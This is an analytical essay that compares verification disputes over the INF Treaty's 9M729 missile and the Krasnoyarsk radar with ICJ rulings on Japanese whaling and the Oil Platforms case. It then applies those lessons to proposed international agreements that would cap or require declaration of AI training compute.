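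On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. The director of national intelligence did not explain publicly what the violation was until the end of November. On 4 December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. The United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

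### Inspections that had expired

The right to inspect had lapsed in May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed the last of the missiles the treaty banned. Continued inspections probably would not have settled the dispute. The negotiators had designed them to confirm that the missiles of the 1980s were gone, and inspectors could visit only the kinds of site that the treaty listed.

The end of inspections may have done more harm to the working relationship. Podvig and Woolf argue that cooperative measures build trust as well as collect data. New START still provided for inspections of long-range nuclear forces, but routine INF visits had ended, so the two governments could not add a look at a new missile to one of them.

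### What Washington kept back

The public finding of 2014 gave so few details that Russian officials could dismiss it as unsubstantiated. *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014), published by the Federation of American Scientists the day after the finding, predicted this. The article also showed how little evidence outsiders had. It used test reports and photographs of a base near Luga to conclude that the missile in violation was possibly the R-500, the older cruise missile of the Iskander system. That December, Gottemoeller said the missile was not the Iskander.

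In the State Department's 2017 compliance report, American officials replied that Washington had supplied "more than enough information for the Russian side to identify the missile in question". Podvig and Woolf accept that Russia could almost certainly identify it, but note that the United States had not formally told Moscow the missile's designation or the nature of the alleged violation.

The American reply was true but missed part of the problem. A government that knows exactly which missile its accuser means can still avoid discussing it if the accusation is vague enough for a general denial. Moscow's answers became more specific as Washington's charges did. After Ford named the missile, Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, admitted that it existed and said its range was too short to break the treaty. A year later he said Russia had flown it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar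 on 18 September 2017, a distance of less than 480 kilometres.

Another state's sensors can partly check that claim, much as they could check the Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar would watch cosmonauts land. The claim did not address the long flights from the fixed launcher. The American case depended on those flights, and Russia, as Coats complained, would not discuss them. But for five years the United States had not told the public that these flights were the issue, so neither journalists nor allied parliaments could press Russia about them.

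Secrecy also delayed the allies' acceptance that Russia had violated the treaty. The Arms Control Association argued in *Russia Must Immediately Resolve INF Treaty Noncompliance Issue* (2017) that the lack of detail made it harder for other countries to put pressure on Russia. According to Ford, the British were the first to accept the finding, because the United States could show them everything through the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement among five English-speaking countries. France and Germany saw less and took much longer. The French hinted that they might find Russia guilty if the United States let them into the Five Eyes, but it declined.

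In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December the alliance's foreign ministers said without qualification that Russia had violated the treaty. Ford says the position changed partly because the number of Russian missiles was growing and partly because the United States was going to leave whether or not its allies agreed. The allies' unanimity is therefore rather weaker evidence than it seemed at the time. British agreement deserves more weight, since it came earlier and from people who had seen the whole file.

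The United States had intelligence methods to protect, but the two disclosures it eventually made, the missile's name and an outline of the tests, do not seem to have revealed much. It is hard to see why it had to wait more than four years to release the name.

### Admission first

Podvig and Woolf write that the Obama administration's offer to help Russia return to compliance apparently depended on Russia first admitting the violation. Moscow had the fairly generous option of calling the breach inadvertent, but it still declined and complained that it could not know what Washington wanted corrected.

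The Trump administration took a similar position. In the State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018), a reporter asked about a proposal then circulating among arms control experts, under which Russians would inspect the American missile defence site in Romania, Americans would look inside a 9M729, and each side would modify its equipment to satisfy the other. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary for arms control, said that some such options had come up in the commission but had made no progress because the Russians would not acknowledge that they were violating the treaty. She said Russia could comply by getting rid of the missile, getting rid of the launcher, or verifiably changing the system so that it could not exceed the limit.

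The third option did not last. On 15 January 2019, at a final meeting in Geneva, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly a banned distance, if the Americans would show that their launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The US delegation refused and said Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. One argument for this demand was that engineers who have fitted a smaller fuel tank can fit a larger one later, and the INF Treaty no longer gave American inspectors any right to check. Washington had rejected a modified radar at Krasnoyarsk for a similar reason.

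But scrapping the missile was a lot to ask of Russia, which would be either giving up a lawful weapon or admitting to years of false denials. Gorbachev could blame the radar on Brezhnev, but Putin had been president or prime minister throughout the 9M729's development.

Washington also had little to offer. In 1989 the Soviet leadership badly wanted START, and the radar was an obstacle to it. Some of Obama's officials similarly thought that no new arms control initiative would win support at home until Russia dealt with the missile. But by then the Russian leadership was unwilling to discuss arms control seriously with Obama, so a threat to withhold an agreement would not work. The threat of new American missiles was more promising in principle. Ford thinks the treaty existed because NATO had deployed its own missiles in the 1980s. But in December 2015 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official,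 told Congress that the United States was committing to military investments "irrespective of Russia's decisions to return to compliance". The Congressional Research Service observes that this could remove Russia's incentive to comply, since compliance would not prevent the American response.

### Russia's accusations against the United States

Russia made three accusations of its own, which Coats dismissed as false. It had raised two of them, about target missiles and drones, as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent all three for the 9M729 dispute.

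The first concerned the rockets that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests. One of them, the Hera, used engines from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres, well inside the banned range. American officials answered that the treaty restricted missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and that the targets had never carried a warhead. The treaty also expressly allowed old rocket stages in research. A rocket that can carry a dummy warhead 1,000 kilometres could presumably be made to carry a real one. But the American answer seems good enough, because the treaty restricted missiles according to what their owners had done with them, and the Russians could watch the tests.

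Russia's complaint about American drones was more awkward. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned vehicle with its own engine that relied on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned those launched from the ground to deliver weapons over the forbidden distances. Some American armed drones flew that far. McKeon replied that drones were "two-way, reusable systems", and the Congressional Research Service adds that they take off and land like aircraft and have pilots, though on the ground. Negotiators in 1987 presumably had one-way weapons in mind, but Russia had a fair point about the wording, because the definition does not mention whether the vehicle returns. Both governments knew what the drones could do and how the United States used them. They disagreed about what the treaty's words covered, as in the quarrel over the radar at Thule, so inspections could not have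 helped.

The third accusation, about the Mk-41 launcher, was the most serious and mainly concerned what the launcher could do. The Mk-41 is a set of vertical launch tubes that American warships use for several kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range that the treaty banned for land-based missiles. In May 2016 a missile defence site with Mk-41 tubes became operational in Romania, and the United States planned another in Poland. Russia said that the treaty banned these launchers because they could fire Tomahawks.

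Washington replied that the treaty covered a launcher only if it was for launching a *ground-launched* cruise missile, and that the Tomahawk was a naval weapon the United States had never fired from this launcher on land. The Congressional Research Service finds the treaty's definitions "somewhat circular", because they define ground-launched missiles and their launchers in terms of each other, but it thinks the text favours the American reading. Washington also said that the version in Romania shared some structural parts with the one on ships but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk.

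If that was true, it was a good answer, but Russia could not confirm it from outside. A satellite photograph shows the tubes but not the software, which an owner can install later. Other arms control agreements had required similar equipment to have a visible difference linked to its function, but the INF Treaty did not require one here.

The two governments had more or less swapped arguments. Washington judged the 9M729 by how far it could fly, while Moscow pointed to how far it had flown from its mobile launcher. Moscow judged the Mk-41 launcher by what it could fire, while Washington pointed partly to what it had fired. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* suggested a one-time exchange of visits, with Americans going to the missile units at Elanskiy and Kapustin Yar and Russians to the sites in Romania and Poland. The visits would not have proved the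 missile's range, but Russian engineers might have learned something useful in Romania. Letting them look would have lost Washington little and left Moscow with one fewer accusation to make.

### The missile with the red box

A decade earlier, Russia had introduced another missile whose compliance was doubtful, the RS-24, and the treaty in question, START, survived. The RS-24 was in effect a Topol-M with extra warheads and a new name. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, required a new type of missile to differ substantially from existing ones, so that nobody could escape its limits by renaming an old missile. Podvig and Woolf explain that Russia introduced the RS-24 because its older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out and the only replacement in production, the Topol-M, carried one warhead.

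The two governments dealt with the new RS-24 missile in START's consultative commission. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007), the American delegation took note of how Russia would account for the missile's one mobile test launcher. The treaty normally required a new type to have "functionally-related observable differences", meaning visible features related to how the missile worked. The RS-24 had none, so the parties settled on a red box for the missile's container, which they called a "removable technological section", and paint or a similar mark for the launcher.

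The red box worked because the facts were not in dispute, even though it could not prove what was inside the container. Both governments knew what the RS-24 was, the United States had decided to accept it, and inspectors only needed to know which missiles to count as RS-24s and which as Topol-Ms. Russia also had no reason to leave the box off, since a missile without one would count as a Topol-M, which was not allowed the extra warheads.

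A painted marking could not have settled the dispute over the 9M729. American officials could already tell the missile from its older relative, and a mark on the canister would not have shown them how much fuel the missile held. A marker might have helped more with the Mk-41 launcher if it were a physical feature that prevented the launch of a Tomahawk. Even then, each side would have had to want the other's explanation to be acceptable.

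The United States accepted the RS-24 without complaint but ended the INF Treaty over the 9M729, even though the RS-24 breach mattered more militarily. By Podvig and Woolf's account, the RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds of strategic warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the INF violation would give Russia no "significant military advantage", although he thought it could undermine other agreements if it went unanswered. Relations were better in 2007, and Russia had brought the RS-24 to the commission openly and proposed a remedy instead of denying that the missile existed, which made the breach easier to forgive.

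### After the treaty

In 2019 Putin announced that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected this moratorium almost at once because of the existing dispute over the 9M729. They believed that the missile had a formerly banned range and that Russia had already deployed it, while Russia maintained that it flew only 480 kilometres and so was not covered by the moratorium.

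Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes a more practical offer from October 2020. Putin proposed that inspectors confirm there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for Russian inspections of the launchers in Romania and Poland. Inspectors would have checked the missile's location, which is much easier to establish than its range. But the missile travels on a truck, so it could have arrived the day after they left. The United States later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures and, in January 2022, limits on missiles of these ranges, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

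Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. According to TASS, the foreign ministry said the conditions for it had vanished and pointed to American missiles in Europe and Asia. The US Army had taken its new Typhon launcher to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025, and Germany wanted to buy some. Typhon fires Tomahawks from a variant of the Mk-41. This supports half of the old Russian complaint, because it shows that launchers of this family can fire cruise missiles from land once fitted with the right equipment, but not that the launchers in Romania ever had that equipment.

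The ministry also applied the rules of the defunct INF Treaty to another American weapon. The US Army had tested its Precision Strike Missile beyond 499 kilometres from HIMARS, a widely used truck-mounted rocket launcher. The ministry correctly noted that this would have made every HIMARS launcher illegal under the treaty. Russia had meanwhile deployed four, possibly five, battalions of the 9M729, and Putin had just announced serial production of a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik.

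### Who let the treaty fail

Fabian Hoffmann, in The Insider, blames only Russia and calls its statements on the moratorium propaganda. Ford blames Russia too, but he also thinks Obama's officials did little more than scold Moscow as it moved from testing the missile to deploying it. Others blame Trump. A collection of reactions by the Arms Control Association (2019) includes the charge that his administration had "played into Putin's hands" by ending the treaty when it should have tried serious diplomacy. In 2018, SIPRI had faulted both governments for dismissing each other's concerns. Podvig and Woolf conclude that in the end neither government was in a position to defend the treaty.

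These accounts partly concern different questions. If the American evidence is sound, and it probably is, Russia broke the treaty and then lied about it for years, and nothing Washington did made it do either. But a violation does not end a treaty by itself. During the six-year dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, and it got the radar dismantled. In 2018 it chose to leave the INF Treaty partly because of China, a concern Russia could not have removed even by destroying every 9M729.

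Stephen Rademaker, a former American arms control official, had warned Congress against withdrawing from the treaty well before Trump decided to do so. He thought that Russia wanted to be rid of the treaty, so an American withdrawal would reward the violator. He said it would be better to make sure that the Russians "alone pay the political and diplomatic price of terminating the treaty". The drawback was that the United States would have kept observing limits that Russia ignored. Mattis at first thought this bearable, but by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable".

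## How a court could have judged the two disputes

Neither dispute went to court, because neither treaty gave a court the power to hear one. But in 2014 the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which hears cases between states, ruled on a very similar argument, over whether Japan was killing whales for scientific research, as its government said. The test it used would have worked well on the Krasnoyarsk radar but been little use on the 9M729. The better guide for the missile is the Court's 2003 ruling about a different missile, which hit a tanker near Kuwait.

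### Japan's research whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. But Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention still allowed a government to let its citizens kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". This permitted-use exception was much like the one in the ABM Treaty's Agreed Statement F, which exempted radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space".

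Japan accepted the moratorium in 1986 and started a research programme the following season. It killed more than 6,700 minke whales under this programme in 18 years, according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Japan began its second programme, JARPA II, in 2005. The yearly target for minke whales rose from about 400 to about 850, and Japan added targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010, calling the research a "guise" for commercial whaling.

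Japan first argued that judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court held that the purpose of the whaling could not "depend simply on that State's perception", and it asked two questions:

- Does the programme involve scientific research?
- Are its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated aims?

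The answer to both questions had to be yes for Japan to succeed. The Court reasoned that governments often have several goals at once and that an official's other motives do not make a research programme unlawful, so it did not ask what Japanese officials privately wanted. But the research aims alone had to justify everything the programme did. For instance, Japan could sell the meat, because the convention allowed that, but it could not kill extra whales to pay for the research. The judges declined to say whether the aims were worthwhile or whether JARPA II was the best way to pursue them, but they expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the basis for its decision.

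### How the judges weighed the evidence

The judges readily accepted that JARPA II involved research, since scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. They also accepted that some of the research required dead whales, because there is no other practical way to examine internal organs and stomach contents. But the number of whales troubled them. Japan could produce no study of whether methods such as satellite tags and tissue samples from live whales might have reduced it. Instead, it offered a single page from 1997 summarising a disagreement among scientists, and an unpublished 2007 paper which included the remark that killing whales "could recover the cost for research".

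Japanese scientists had worked out their sample sizes with a standard equation that Australia did not dispute, but the answer depended heavily on what they put into it. One of their aims was to detect a change in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If that share started at 90 per cent, they calculated that they would need to kill this many minke whales each year:

| Yearly fall to detect | Six-year study | Twelve-year study |
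|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

For a steady trend, the numbers roughly follow the rule

n ∝ 1 / (r² × T³)

where n is the number of whales a year, r the yearly change to detect and T the length of the study. Doubling the length of the study therefore cuts the yearly catch to about an eighth. JARPA II's designers chose six years for minke whales but twelve for the two larger species, although Japan justified the bigger catch largely by the need to study how the three species competed. Japan's explanation for the six years changed during the case, and its own expert witness, Lars Walløe, called the choice "arbitrary". For most of the other measurements, too, the research plan gave little reason for choosing values that led to about 850 whales. The judges thought this supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had started with the total and worked backwards.

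The targets for the larger whales were too low. The Japanese scientists calculated that they needed at least 131 of each species a year to detect one of the changes they were looking for, but they planned to kill 50.

Japan then departed from its plan. In seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Its catch of minke whales averaged about 450 a year and fell to 103 in 2012–13. Japan blamed a fire on its main ship and sabotage by activists, and said it had spared the humpbacks because the whaling commission's chair asked it to. These reasons probably explain at least part of the shortfall. But Japan never revised its aims or targets, and it told the Court that the smaller catches could still give useful results, which made it hard to see why it had needed 850 minke whales. By the time of the judgment it had killed about 3,600 of them but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers,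 one using data from seven whales and the other from two.

The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan had not issued the permits for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II. It did not decide whether the whaling was commercial, because it read the convention's bans as covering all whaling outside the research exception, apart from subsistence whaling by indigenous peoples.

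### The dissenting judges

Four judges dissented, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case. Judge Owada argued that a court must presume a government's good faith, and that Australia should have had to prove the programme unreasonable, rather than Japan having to prove it reasonable. Judge Abraham thought the words "for purposes of" referred to a state's aims, so the majority was in effect accusing Japan of bad faith based only on doubts. Judges Yusuf and Bennouna objected that the bans Australia relied on applied to commercial whaling, and that the Court had not shown Japan's programme to be commercial.

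The complaint about the burden of proof has some merit. Many of the majority's criticisms were that Japan had failed to explain something, and the court conceded that poor explanations do not prove poor science. But Japan was claiming an exception and had the research files, so it was in the best position to explain. Some of the criticisms also rested on more than missing explanations, since the figures of 131 and 50 both came from Japan's own plan. Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, said Japan did not have to show that its decision was right, only that it was justifiable and supported by coherent scientific reasoning.

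### Krasnoyarsk in 1985

If the United States had sued over the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1985, and both governments had accepted the court's authority, the facts would have been easy to establish. The Soviet Union did not deny where the radar stood or which way it faced, so American lawyers could have argued most of the case without secret intelligence, though they might have had to release some photographs to prove the antenna's tilt.

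The Soviet side would have passed the first half of the whaling test, because a radar of that size would certainly track some satellites, but it would have had much more trouble with the second half. Starodubov had said the radar would follow manned launches and landings, but these took place behind it or to one side. This is a worse mismatch than any in JARPA II, where catching fifty fin whales a year would at least have yielded some data.

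The judges would then have asked for an explanation. Soviet officials had reportedly said that the radar's function would be clear once they finished it. In 1985 a court would indeed have had only a design to judge, with no record of use comparable to Japan's catches and papers, but later use could not have changed the direction the radar faced. The Soviet side could also have argued that the site was cheap to build on. The test allows that argument, since a state need not choose the best possible means. Cost could explain why a space-tracking radar stood near a railway, but not why it faced north-east.

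A court could have ruled on the radar without finding out what it was for. Agreed Statement F allowed only five uses, so the judges could have rejected space tracking and verification without settling the disagreement between the CIA and the Pentagon over the radar's actual use. Their reasoning would have been stronger than the majority's in the whaling case. Judges Yusuf and Bennouna could object there that a ban on commercial whaling doesn't cover other kinds of whaling, but Agreed Statement F ruled out every use it didn't list. The court would also have struggled to establish the real motive, because the Soviet papers that later revealed it were secret or not yet written, and much of Washington had guessed wrong.

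The court would have applied the test only to the purpose that the Soviet Union declared. If Pike and Rich had been right that the radar was for guiding anti-satellite weapons, it would arguably have been lawful, but Moscow would have had to admit that purpose to use it as a defense. A government that gives a false explanation can therefore lose a case it would have won by telling the truth, which seems a reasonable consequence of lying to the court.

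The legal questions about the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been harder for a court than the factual ones. The Soviet side could have argued that an unfinished radar was not "deployed", and it would surely have raised the American radar at Thule, an issue Washington would not necessarily have won. Judges regularly settle such questions about what a treaty means, but the two governments never settled these between themselves.

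### The 9M729 in late 2018

By the end of November 2018 Coats had made the American case public. It depended on whether the missile that Russia had flown a long way from a fixed launcher was the same one it had flown from a truck. The whaling test does not help to establish that, because a missile that flies 480 kilometres and one that flies 2,000 are both reasonable weapons for an army. The INF Treaty banned the longer-range one whatever its purpose. The treaty did have an exception for testing naval and air-launched missiles from land, but a court could not have applied it without knowing which missile had flown.

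The closest precedent is the International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms*. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. To succeed in its plea of self-defence before the Court, it had to prove that Iran had fired the missile. Much of its evidence has a counterpart in the 9M729 dispute.

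| Evidence about the tanker | The Court's view | Counterpart in late 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures of alleged launch sites | Not clear enough, even with experts' help | Any pictures of the test pad at Kapustin Yar |
| Fragments of missiles from earlier attacks | "suggestive, but no more" | The 9M729's likeness to other Russian missiles |
| A threat by Iran's president three months before | Not sufficient | Russian officials' stated wish to leave the treaty |
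| Shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran | Worth no more than their original source | NATO's statement that Russia had broken the treaty |

The United States also offered a statement from a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave it ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the missile's direction. Experts for the two sides disagreed about the maximum range of the Silkworm, the type of missile that the United States said had hit the ship. The judges did not choose between them, because several models existed with different ranges and there was no direct evidence of the type that had struck. They also did not decide whether Iraq had fired the missile, as Iran suggested, and held only that the United States had not met its burden of proof.

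On the public evidence of late 2018, the United States would probably have failed to meet that burden again, because Coats had offered no evidence for his claims. NATO's support would have added little by itself, since most of the allies relied on what Washington had shown them. A ruling against the United States would not have meant that Russia was innocent, though Moscow would no doubt have presented it that way.

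It is not entirely clear how much proof a court would have required. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the International Court of Justice (2007) spoke of a standard "appropriate to charges of exceptional gravity". Building a secret missile is far less grave than genocide, so the standard would presumably have been lower. But an unsupported statement by one party would not have met any plausible standard.

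### Evidence that one side holds

The case would therefore have depended on intelligence that the United States was unwilling to release. Even if the United States had shown it to the judges in private, a judge who was Russian or whom Russia had chosen would have seen it. A state with no judge of its own nationality on the Court may choose one for the case, as Australia did in the whaling dispute.

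Russia had the best evidence, the missile and its test records, but a court might not have made it hand them over. In the genocide case, Serbia produced records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia's lawyer, Sakib Softic, says in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that his team asked the judges to order full disclosure and the judges refused because they already had enough evidence. The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat al-Khasawneh, argued in a dissenting opinion published by the International Court of Justice that the Court should have required unedited copies or been more willing to draw inferences. Judges who took his approach might have held Russia's silence about the long flights against it, but they might equally have asked why Washington was withholding its own evidence.

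The United States could perhaps have won by releasing only enough tracking data to prove one long flight from the fixed launcher, without trying to prove which missile had made it. Russia was in a stronger position over the 9M729 than Japan in the whaling case or the United States in the tanker case, because it denied the accusation, while they relied on an exception or a justification that they could not support. Once the flight was proved, Russia would have needed the exception for naval and air-launched missiles, and a court that followed the whaling judgment would have looked to Russia to explain the flight. This approach might also have revealed less about American intelligence than publishing intercepted telemetry. But Russia could still have named the Kalibr and produced records to match, and Washington would again have had to prove that the missile was the 9M729.

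### Whether the governments would have agreed to a court

The International Court of Justice can judge a dispute only if both states consent. Australia and Japan had each made a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction, and the Genocide Convention contains a clause that sends disputes to the court. Such consent is hard to escape later. Japan argued that the whaling case fell under the exclusion of maritime boundary disputes in Australia's declaration, but the judges unanimously rejected this.

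The ABM and INF treaties had no such clause, and probably neither government would have accepted one. Each would have risked losing in public on a matter of national security, and each could have left the treaty on six months' notice if it disliked the result. It is therefore very unlikely that a court would have settled either dispute. But an allied government or a parliament can still use the whaling test as a way of reasoning, without anyone's consent.

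### Whether judges know enough

Owada thought that a court of law was not qualified to say what counts as scientific research and "should not try to pretend that it can". The majority mostly avoided that question by comparing Japan's plan with Japan's own calculations, catches and explanations, rather than choosing between rival theories about whales. A court could have treated the radar similarly, since competent engineers on both sides would have agreed about the horizon and the bearing.

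The objection is stronger for the missile. Experts could have disagreed about how much fuel it held, how fast the engine burned it and what counted as the "standard design mode". The judges in the tanker case did not resolve a much simpler disagreement about whether a missile could fly 95 kilometres or 105.

Bennouna would have left the science to the whaling convention's own bodies, which included a committee of scientists that reviewed research plans. Yusuf noted that this committee had never recommended against the JARPA II permits. Arms control had nothing equivalent, and leaving the matter to the consultative commissions would have left it undecided.

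### A pretext that passes the test

A more serious weakness is that the court judges the state's design against aims that the state itself chooses. Japan might have won if it had kept the target at 400 minke whales, given a reason for each number and revised the plan when catches fell short, even if its officials still wanted the meat. Payne (2014) points out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not bar future Japanese whaling that met the convention's requirements.

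Starodubov, too, would have done better to claim only that the radar would track whatever satellites crossed the north-eastern sky, which was true. The judges could still have asked why anyone needed so large a radar to track so few satellites. To pass comfortably, Soviet engineers would have had to add antennas at steeper angles, as they had on the satellite-tracking version of the Hen House.

That would have helped somewhat by making the pretext expensive, but it would not have made the radar harmless. The satellite-tracking Hen House also had an antenna at 20 degrees, so the Krasnoyarsk antenna, though suited to missile warning, would have needed no special excuse. Under the whaling judgment, a state may have more than one goal, provided the declared goal alone justifies the whole design. A radar in the middle of Siberia that was good at tracking satellites could have met that condition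 and still given early warning of missiles.

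## What an AI agreement would have to permit and forbid

A radar like that could have been lawful because the ABM Treaty banned large radars by their power and then exempted some by their purpose. Anyone who wants to limit AI training has to choose between the same two kinds of rule. No government has adopted such limits, but researchers have published proposals specific enough to show what governments would argue about.

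The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It would bar anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until doing so is safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement and enforce it on everyone else. The draft sorts training runs by how much compute they use.

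| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it is further training of an existing model | Banned |

The last row deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those weights, but it could stop people from improving the models much.

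Before starting a training run, a developer in the middle band would have to send the agreement's technical body all its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. They would also check that the code used only techniques the technical body had listed as allowed. During the run, the body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

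The draft would also let the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe by the ...", who heads the body. Weather forecasting is not named but could presumably qualify under the last category. An exempted run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, though either the United States or China could veto the exception.

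Under the draft, the parties must assume that any unauthorised project that breaks the limits aims at superintelligence, so a state could not defend itself by explaining what the model was for. Washington did something similar at Gomel, where it accepted the Soviet explanation of the radar parts but still called them a violation. States would therefore argue about purpose before a training run, when one of them asked for an exception.

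### Estimating the compute of a run

The usual estimate for a language model, six operations per weight per word fragment of data, has a simple origin. To predict the next fragment, or token, the computer uses each weight, or parameter, in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of data therefore needs

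6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run is 20 per cent over the draft's limit. If the developer cut the data to 1.6 trillion tokens, the run would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP and could go ahead with approval, though the resulting model would probably be about as capable. The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit was arbitrary in the same way, and a treaty can work with an arbitrary limit.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and sustain half their top speed. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would finish the example run in two weeks.

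### What each rule would leave to argue about

The cap on compute resembles the limit on radar power in Agreed Statement F. Engineers can calculate both without knowing anyone's intentions, so disputes would mostly be about how to count. The draft already settles how to count less precise operations, which chips can do faster. It uses either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

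The draft is less clear about what counts as a single run. It bans "any post-training run" above 10²³ FLOP, and a lawyer could ask whether five runs of 9 × 10²² on the same model are one run or five. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and a government might say that this is not training. These questions are somewhat like the question of what a cruise missile's "standard design mode" is. They would matter a great deal to a state just under the limit, but hardly at all to one that had used a hundred times the permitted compute.

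The list of allowed techniques is more like a design rule, such as the INF Treaty's requirement that a test launcher be fixed and look different from an army launcher. An inspector can read the code and see which methods it uses. But engineers constantly adjust their methods, and the draft defines methods broadly enough to include how a developer selects data and divides the work among chips. The parties would have to decide when a modified method became a new one, and the argument could be bitter because Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method as evidence of banned research. A developer that wanted a new method approved might also have to reveal it to a rival country's inspectors, and the approval would not settle what the model was for.

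The exceptions raise the same problem as the space-tracking radar. Suppose a state asks to train a medical model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To read doctors' notes and answer patients' questions, the model would need a good command of ordinary language and a lot of general knowledge, which would be useful for many other things. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a comparison from biological weapons, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A weather model trained only on temperatures, winds and air pressures would be an easier case, because it could not write software whatever its owner intended. The draft's article on training sets no upper limit on an exempt run, just as Agreed Statement F set none on the power of a space-tracking radar.

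Governments might also disagree about which uses are harmless. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the parties would have to agree on why they were limiting AI as well as on the limit, and that the possible reasons range from human extinction to unemployment. A model that designs proteins would probably not trouble a government worried about superintelligence, but it might well alarm one worried about engineered pandemics, even if the state training it sincerely intended to use it for medicine.

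The draft improves on the ABM Treaty by settling what happens while the parties disagree. Moscow judged for itself that its radar qualified for an exemption and kept building for years while Washington objected. Under the draft, a training run that needed permission could not start until permission was granted, so a deadlock would favour the country that objected. This makes a false declaration less useful, but it also lets either country block the other's medical research out of spite or for commercial advantage. The article on training does not require inspectors to give a reason for refusing. A government that expected its research to be blocked this way might prefer not to sign.

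Another proposal, from Dean and Larsen (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would apply a purpose rule to nearly everything an AI company does. Companies would log their computing work and sort it into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. To slow progress, a company would shift compute from the first category to the second. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the total. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but think that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Any such figure depends on first agreeing what counts as capabilities research. An experiment meant to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and the company could honestly describe it either way.

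### Declaring runs instead of banning them

Daley considers a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow the run to be monitored. Either could still train a model of any size for any purpose.

This removes most of the reason to lie about purpose. A state might still describe a military model as a medical one to keep the work secret, but it would not need the lie to make the run legal. The case is closer to that of the RS-24 missile, which the United States had decided to accept and only needed to count correctly. The parties could still disagree about whether a run had crossed the threshold, or how to add up work spread over several companies or countries.

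The agreement would give governments warning, which Daley admits is "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". He thinks it could appeal to governments that expect to keep developing AI and do not expect a small lead to last. A country that thought a temporary lead would become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. The warning would also have to come early, because a model is hard to take back once it has been trained and copied.

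Warning is not enough for anyone who fears the model itself. The United States could have avoided the Krasnoyarsk dispute by letting both sides build any radar they declared, but the ABM Treaty would then have done little to prevent a nationwide missile defence. Similarly, Daley's agreement is easier to keep largely because it restrains the parties less.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

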